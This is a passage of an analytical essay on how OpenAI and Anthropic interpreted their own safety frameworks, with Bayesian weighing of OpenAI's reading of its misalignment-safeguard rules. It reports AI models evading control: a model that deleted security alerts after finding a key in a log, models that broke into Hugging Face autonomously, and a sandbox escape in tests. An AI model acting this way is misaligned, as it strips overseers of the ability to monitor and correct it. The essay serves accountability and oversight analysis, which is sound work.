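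A precaution under one clause can also give the company an excuse under another. One reader of the article in Obsolete asked whether treating Opus 4 only *as if* it had reached ASL-3 meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken its old promise to define ASL-4 first. Anthropic doesn't appear to have used that argument, and it had already dropped the promise.

Anthropic dealt with a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that it had identified and mitigated the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage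 by the model, as it had earlier promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The finding was convenient for the company, but Anthropic then did at least part of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, so two careful people could put the decision in opposite columns of the table.

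## Weighing the evidence together in one case: OpenAI's misalignment safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Critics said the company had skipped protections that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them for this model. The framework's wording and the company's explanation are both public, so outsiders can examine this looser reading more closely than most such readings.

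### One row of a table

The dispute concerns the row of the April 2025 framework that covers models rated High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The row describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards OpenAI requires in the next. These include safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", which is heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

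The risk column describes a model that gets around the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it, and so undermines OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The danger arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

A separate table covers abilities that OpenAI was still studying, including long-range autonomy. The "potential response" in the entry for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report, a written case that the protections are good enough, if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Because this response appears in that entry, it probably applies only to models with long-range autonomy, although its wording alone would cover every model rated High.

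In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity for the first time. In a note in the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment at that level. It said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurred together with long-range autonomy.

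### The case for OpenAI's reading

Because the framework's safeguards are "risk-specific", it makes sense to read the safeguards column as a response to the risk column. The only danger in this row that misalignment safeguards could address is a model escaping its constraints, and the drafters described that danger as arising with long-range autonomy. If a model can't sustain a long operation by itself, the safeguards have little to prevent. The framework's general standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, also supports this reading.

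An outside reader also noticed the ambiguity long before it mattered. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch reviewed the new framework in April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. He thought the stricter reading more likely, but he distrusts OpenAI and had no reason to invent a loophole for it, so his doubt is good evidence that the wording was unclear.

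### The case for the stricter reading

In the safeguards column, the drafters limited these safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. They could have added "of models with long-range autonomy" in the same place.

OpenAI's reading also makes part of the framework largely redundant. If the misalignment safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy, they mostly repeat the entry for long-range autonomy. The requirement in the cybersecurity row would still be firmer, since the long-range autonomy entry lists only a "potential" response, but it is odd to write both.

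The appendix on misalignment safeguards provides the strongest argument. It lists several claims OpenAI could make to show that a model is safe enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. This claim makes much more sense if every High cybersecurity model needs a safeguards case and a lack of autonomy is one way to make that case. It would be pointless for a High cybersecurity model if the safeguards applied only to models already known to have long-range autonomy.

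On this view, the two readings differ mainly over the burden of proof. OpenAI has to demonstrate that the model lacks autonomy under the stricter reading, but under OpenAI's own reading it needs a safeguards case only if it finds that the model has autonomy. The difference matters most when nobody can measure autonomy well, as in February 2026.

### The complaint and OpenAI's defence

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore violating California's SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Even if the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

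After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" and suggested that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had also looked into the matter and found the company's explanations unconvincing.

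OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Calvin and Mowshowitz seem to overstate how clear the text is, given that Stein-Perlman was unsure about this point ten months earlier. But an ambiguous text doesn't show that OpenAI's account of what the drafters intended is true, and the company has produced no dated document to support that account.

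### Records and explanations

The system card is the most informative public record, largely because of what OpenAI admitted in it. The company had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but it checked their actions only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. It also wrote that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models work at a computer's command line.

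These admissions count against forgetting, because whoever wrote them evidently still understood what the safeguards were for. They could clearly explain the danger that a capable model would copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research, and they had compared the existing monitoring with the standard a report would have to meet. The staff could still have forgotten a much narrower point, that the drafters meant the safeguards to apply whether or not a model was autonomous.

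OpenAI's admission that its monitoring was weak is harder to use against the other explanations. A company that sincerely believed no report was due might mention the weakness because it planned to fix it, and OpenAI said it was speeding up that work. A company with a motive might first have checked whether it could comply, found that it couldn't, and then concluded that it didn't have to. A company trying to hide an evasion would probably have left the admission out, although it might have included it to avoid misleading the public in breach of California law.

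The card contains evidence on both sides about whether the model lacked autonomy. The model solved 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor, which OpenAI described as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, it set off alerts and was locked out. It then found a key in a log file, got into the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. US government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

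On the other hand, the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage operations. In other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since a model that can work for many hours may still be unable to complete a serious attack unaided. The company's judgment was therefore defensible, but it relied on the argument that the model lacked the necessary ability, and Apollo Research had warned in the same card that the model's growing skill at sabotage may reduce confidence in such arguments.

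### Timing and direction

No earlier OpenAI model had been rated High in cybersecurity, so the clause had never applied. It is therefore unsurprising that the company's interpretation of it first became public with this launch.

The company had some warning, however. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card predicted that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". OpenAI then spent months preparing safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and testers were trying to break them by December. The staff doing this work presumably consulted the row that also lists the misalignment safeguards. The phrase "recently realized" is consistent with staff having read the row OpenAI's way all along and noticed the other reading only at the end, but also with their having noticed late that one required item was missing.

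OpenAI had also fallen behind on the tests it needed. In April 2025, it wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was developing threat models and evaluations for long-range autonomy. Ten months later it still had no robust ones, even though it had an exemption that depended on what such tests would show.

The safeguards would have mattered in practice, because OpenAI's staff were using the model heavily. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says that early versions helped the team improve training and support the release of later versions. The commercial stakes were also high, since OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding and Anthropic released a rival model the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex.

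Evidence about direction is mixed. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but the system card is more tentative. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three of its cybersecurity tests. The company could have argued that the tests were too easy, since it considered passing them necessary but not sufficient. Applying the High rating anyway was a strict decision, and Mowshowitz praised it.

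The company used a different standard for autonomy. It couldn't rule out this ability with robust tests either, but it said it did not "yet have evidence" of it and proceeded as if the model lacked it. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have applied the same caution in both places, which would have required the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading. The inconsistency is suspicious because only the misuse safeguards were ready. Still, these are only two decisions about one model, and OpenAI did have some evidence that the model's autonomy was limited.

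### Documents that would settle the matter

The most useful documents would be drafts of the cybersecurity row from early 2025, with their comments. A draft that included autonomy in the safeguards column, beside a note such as "already covered on the left, cut for space", would strongly support OpenAI's account. A comment that the safeguards should apply to every High model because autonomy is hard to measure would refute it. The Safety Advisory Group approves OpenAI's threat models, so its documents from that spring may also show why the phrase is there.

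OpenAI's plan for its first High cybersecurity model, probably from autumn 2025, would show how staff read the row before the launch. If the plan required misalignment safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy, somebody changed the reading later. The first message pointing out the ambiguity would help date the change and show what prompted it. The group's written reasoning about GPT-5.3-Codex should show whether the group set a standard for the autonomy tests before seeing the results.

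### What accounting can say about starting odds

Ideally, the starting probabilities for a calculation would come from many similar cases, but nobody has a collection of disputed safety rules whose true history is known. The nearest large body of evidence concerns restatements, in which companies correct financial accounts they have already published.

Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The Importance of Distinguishing Errors from Irregularities in Restatement Research*, separate honest mistakes from deliberate misreporting by the circumstances of the correction. They count a restatement as an irregularity if the company described it as fraud or something similar, if it led to an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Justice Department, or if the company commissioned an independent investigation. They count the rest as errors. Share prices fell much further after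 irregularities than after errors, which suggests that the two groups really do differ.

*An Analysis of the Underlying Causes Attributed to Restatements* (Plumlee and Yohn, 2010) examines the reasons companies gave for restatements between 2003 and 2006. Companies attributed more than half to basic internal errors, over a third to features of the accounting standards, such as a lack of clarity, and only about 3% to intentional manipulation.

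The 3% figure can't be used as the probability that OpenAI knowingly reinterpreted its rule, because the research doesn't cover two other possibilities. Every restatement begins with accounts that were wrong, so none is equivalent to a faithful clarification of a rule. The research also has no category for motivated forgetting, so an accountant who sincerely settles on a flattering treatment of an unclear standard would usually count as having made an error.

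Accounting rules come from outside the company and auditors check how it applies them, whereas OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. Manipulation may be more common where nobody checks, and it is certainly harder to discover. The companies in Plumlee and Yohn's study also described their own mistakes, and few would volunteer that they had cheated. Investigations are a poor substitute for these self-reports when no authority has yet looked closely at how companies read their safety rules. The research gives a reason not to assume bad faith whenever a company gets a rule wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how likely bad faith is in this case.

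### Why timing and direction overlap

It is tempting to treat the timing and the direction of OpenAI's reading as two independent signs of a motive. Suppose that each sign would appear 80% of the time at a company whose wish to be free of the rule shaped its reading, and 40% of the time at a company without that motive. Multiplying them gives:

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4) = 4

But commercial pressure can produce both signs together. As a launch approaches, staff check the required safeguards, and disputes arise only over the unfinished ones, where a looser reading saves time. So if a reading appeared at launch, we should expect it to favour the company, even if the staff are honest.

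Suppose that when the suspicious timing is present, the suspicious direction accompanies it 90% of the time at a company without a motive and 95% of the time at a company with one. The two signs together are then worth:

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.76 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.1

Almost all of this comes from the timing. The direction of the change would add more if OpenAI had a long record of reading burdensome clauses loosely and easy ones strictly when no launch was near.

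### Combining the evidence

A reader can weigh the four explanations by multiplying the starting probability of each by the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of the four products gives the new probabilities. The figures below are invented to illustrate the case of a reader inclined to believe OpenAI.

| | Faithful clarification | Loss of understanding | Motivated forgetting | Knowing reinterpretation |
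|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Chance of the row's wording | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of the card's admissions | 40% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of the timing and direction together | 36% | 36% | 76% | 76% |
| Product | 0.0216 | 0.0027 | 0.0228 | 0.0057 |
| New probability | 41% | 5% | 43% | 11% |

In the figures for the wording, the actual text is less likely if OpenAI's account is true, because drafters who wanted the autonomy condition would probably have repeated it in the safeguards column. It is still not very unlikely, because people who write tables often expect readers to read across the row. The figures for the admissions are based on the assumptions that staff who had forgotten what the clause meant would seldom describe its purpose so well, and that staff who were deliberately evading it would seldom volunteer how weak their monitoring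 was.

This reader ends up almost evenly divided between a faithful clarification and a convenient belief that staff sincerely held. Treating timing and direction as independent would have lowered the probability of a faithful clarification to 28% and raised the combined probability of the two explanations that involve a motive from 54% to 69%. That shift would come only from counting the launch twice, but someone could easily mistake it for a finding about OpenAI.

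A sceptic who starts with much less trust in the company and thinks the text is nearly unambiguous would disagree with several of the figures. This sceptic would also expect a company knowingly evading a rule to make candid admissions fairly often, because its lawyers would want them on record.

| | Faithful clarification | Loss of understanding | Motivated forgetting | Knowing reinterpretation |
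|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of the row's wording | 15% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of the card's admissions | 40% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of the timing and direction together | 36% | 36% | 76% | 76% |
| New probability | 5% | 2% | 40% | 53% |

Both readers thought from the start that genuine forgetting was unlikely, and the evidence made them more confident. They also give motivated forgetting about the same probability. They disagree sharply about whether OpenAI was faithful or knew what it was doing, and nothing in the public record forces either of them to change their mind.

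One good document could do so, such as an early draft with the autonomy condition in the safeguards column. Suppose such a draft would exist in 50% of cases where the drafters meant the condition and 2% where they didn't. Finding one would then raise the first reader's probability of a faithful clarification to about 95%, and the sceptic's from 5% to 57%. OpenAI could easily search for such a draft. It hasn't published one, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies rarely release drafts.

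Both tables assume that the drafters had a view. The drafters may have described the risk and listed some safeguards without considering a model that was skilled at hacking but not very autonomous. Misalignment safeguards were new in the 2025 framework. By Stein-Perlman's account, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had only one sentence on alignment, which concerned the critical level of risk. If nobody had thought the question through, "our intended meaning" describes a decision OpenAI made in 2026, and the honest way to announce it would have been an open amendment.

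### When the models became autonomous

Observers could later check OpenAI's reading against what the company did. If the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, the company should have had them ready when its models acquired that autonomy.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. That week the company also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were behind the Hugging Face break-in.

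The models had reportedly worked by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that this seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on in February, and asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so by its own reading the misalignment safeguards should have applied to large-scale internal use of the model.

In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or other use of its models with tools. So it had some protection, and the gap may have been in testing rather than in the internal deployment that the clause names. A misalignment safeguards report for GPT-5.6 Sol, completed before July, would be good evidence that the company took its own condition seriously. If there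 was no report and nobody had asked whether the model was autonomous enough to need one, the February reading had worked more like a waiver. But the incident can't show what the drafters meant in 2025, because a company can read a rule correctly and still fail to follow it.

### The dispute over the Critical threshold

The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several people who thought they had. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this, because the model had spent a weekend trying different attacks and had combined several previously unknown flaws.

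Johnston also saw room for dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. The framework might require something like control of an operating system's core. But that objection applies to only half of the definition, since the other half, about carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a broad goal, doesn't mention severity. OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack wasn't novel, that the target wasn't hardened, or that the model had more guidance than it seemed.

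OpenAI made none of these arguments publicly at the time. It didn't answer the magazine's specific questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed as High and not Critical. It gave no detailed reply to the argument about Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company read the threshold narrowly or had facts about the attack that they lacked.

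The evidence on Astra was more direct. In tests by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to break out and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control, which is close to the severity Johnston had in mind. These results led OpenAI to make its September 1 designation, which was costly. According to Fortune (2026), the company saw sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, yet it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced abilities.

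### How OpenAI read "halt further development"

The clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. The company never stopped all work on Astra.

On August 7, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. By August 18, some training and evaluation of Astra met the controls, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused. The company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, four days before it announced the designation, but still held back some smaller experiments.

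The two-week pause in training is weak evidence about the clause, because OpenAI attributes it to the Hugging Face incident. The August 7 measures are more revealing, because there OpenAI treated the rule as a bar on work without adequate controls. Axios likewise reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, although the word in the table is "halt".

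The framework's text gives OpenAI a respectable defence. A separate section covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and it requires extra safeguards during development without mentioning a halt. In early August, the company only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold. By the time it made the designation, it had put new controls in place and tested them, not just specified them. It had also held back larger runs for future versions of Astra, so its caution extended beyond the model that had crossed the threshold.

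The weakness in this defence is that the company decides when suspicion becomes a designation. If it can wait to designate a model until its safeguards are finished, the halt may never apply. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule that level out. Had it applied the same approach to Critical on August 7, it should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had specified its new standard. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, so it isn't clear that the standard was complete on the day it allowed some work to continue.

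OpenAI read the table more loosely than its wording suggests, but the evidence of a motive is weaker than in February. OpenAI announced its suspicion within a day of forming it, accepted delays and described what it had left running. If the reading was self-serving, it still burdened OpenAI much more than the one it used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Whether the wording changed

In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. In August, it promised a broader revision, and its September designation still used the 2025 thresholds. Neither the August announcement nor the September designation included new wording for the disputed row. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework has a loss-of-control category that covers a model evading its developer's controls, but that definition doesn't settle which models need misalignment safeguards under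 the older document.

OpenAI's practice changed more than its text. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring could lead staff to pause an activity within about an hour of discovering concerning behaviour. This partly meets what the stricter reading would have required for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The requirement depends on a model's general capability and doesn't need a separate finding about its autonomy.

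A revised row that added the autonomy condition would keep the February promise, but it would be weak evidence of what the drafters meant in 2025, because OpenAI had already publicly committed to that answer. A row that required the safeguards for every High model would be equally weak evidence against the company, because the break-in at Hugging Face gave it a good reason to change its mind.
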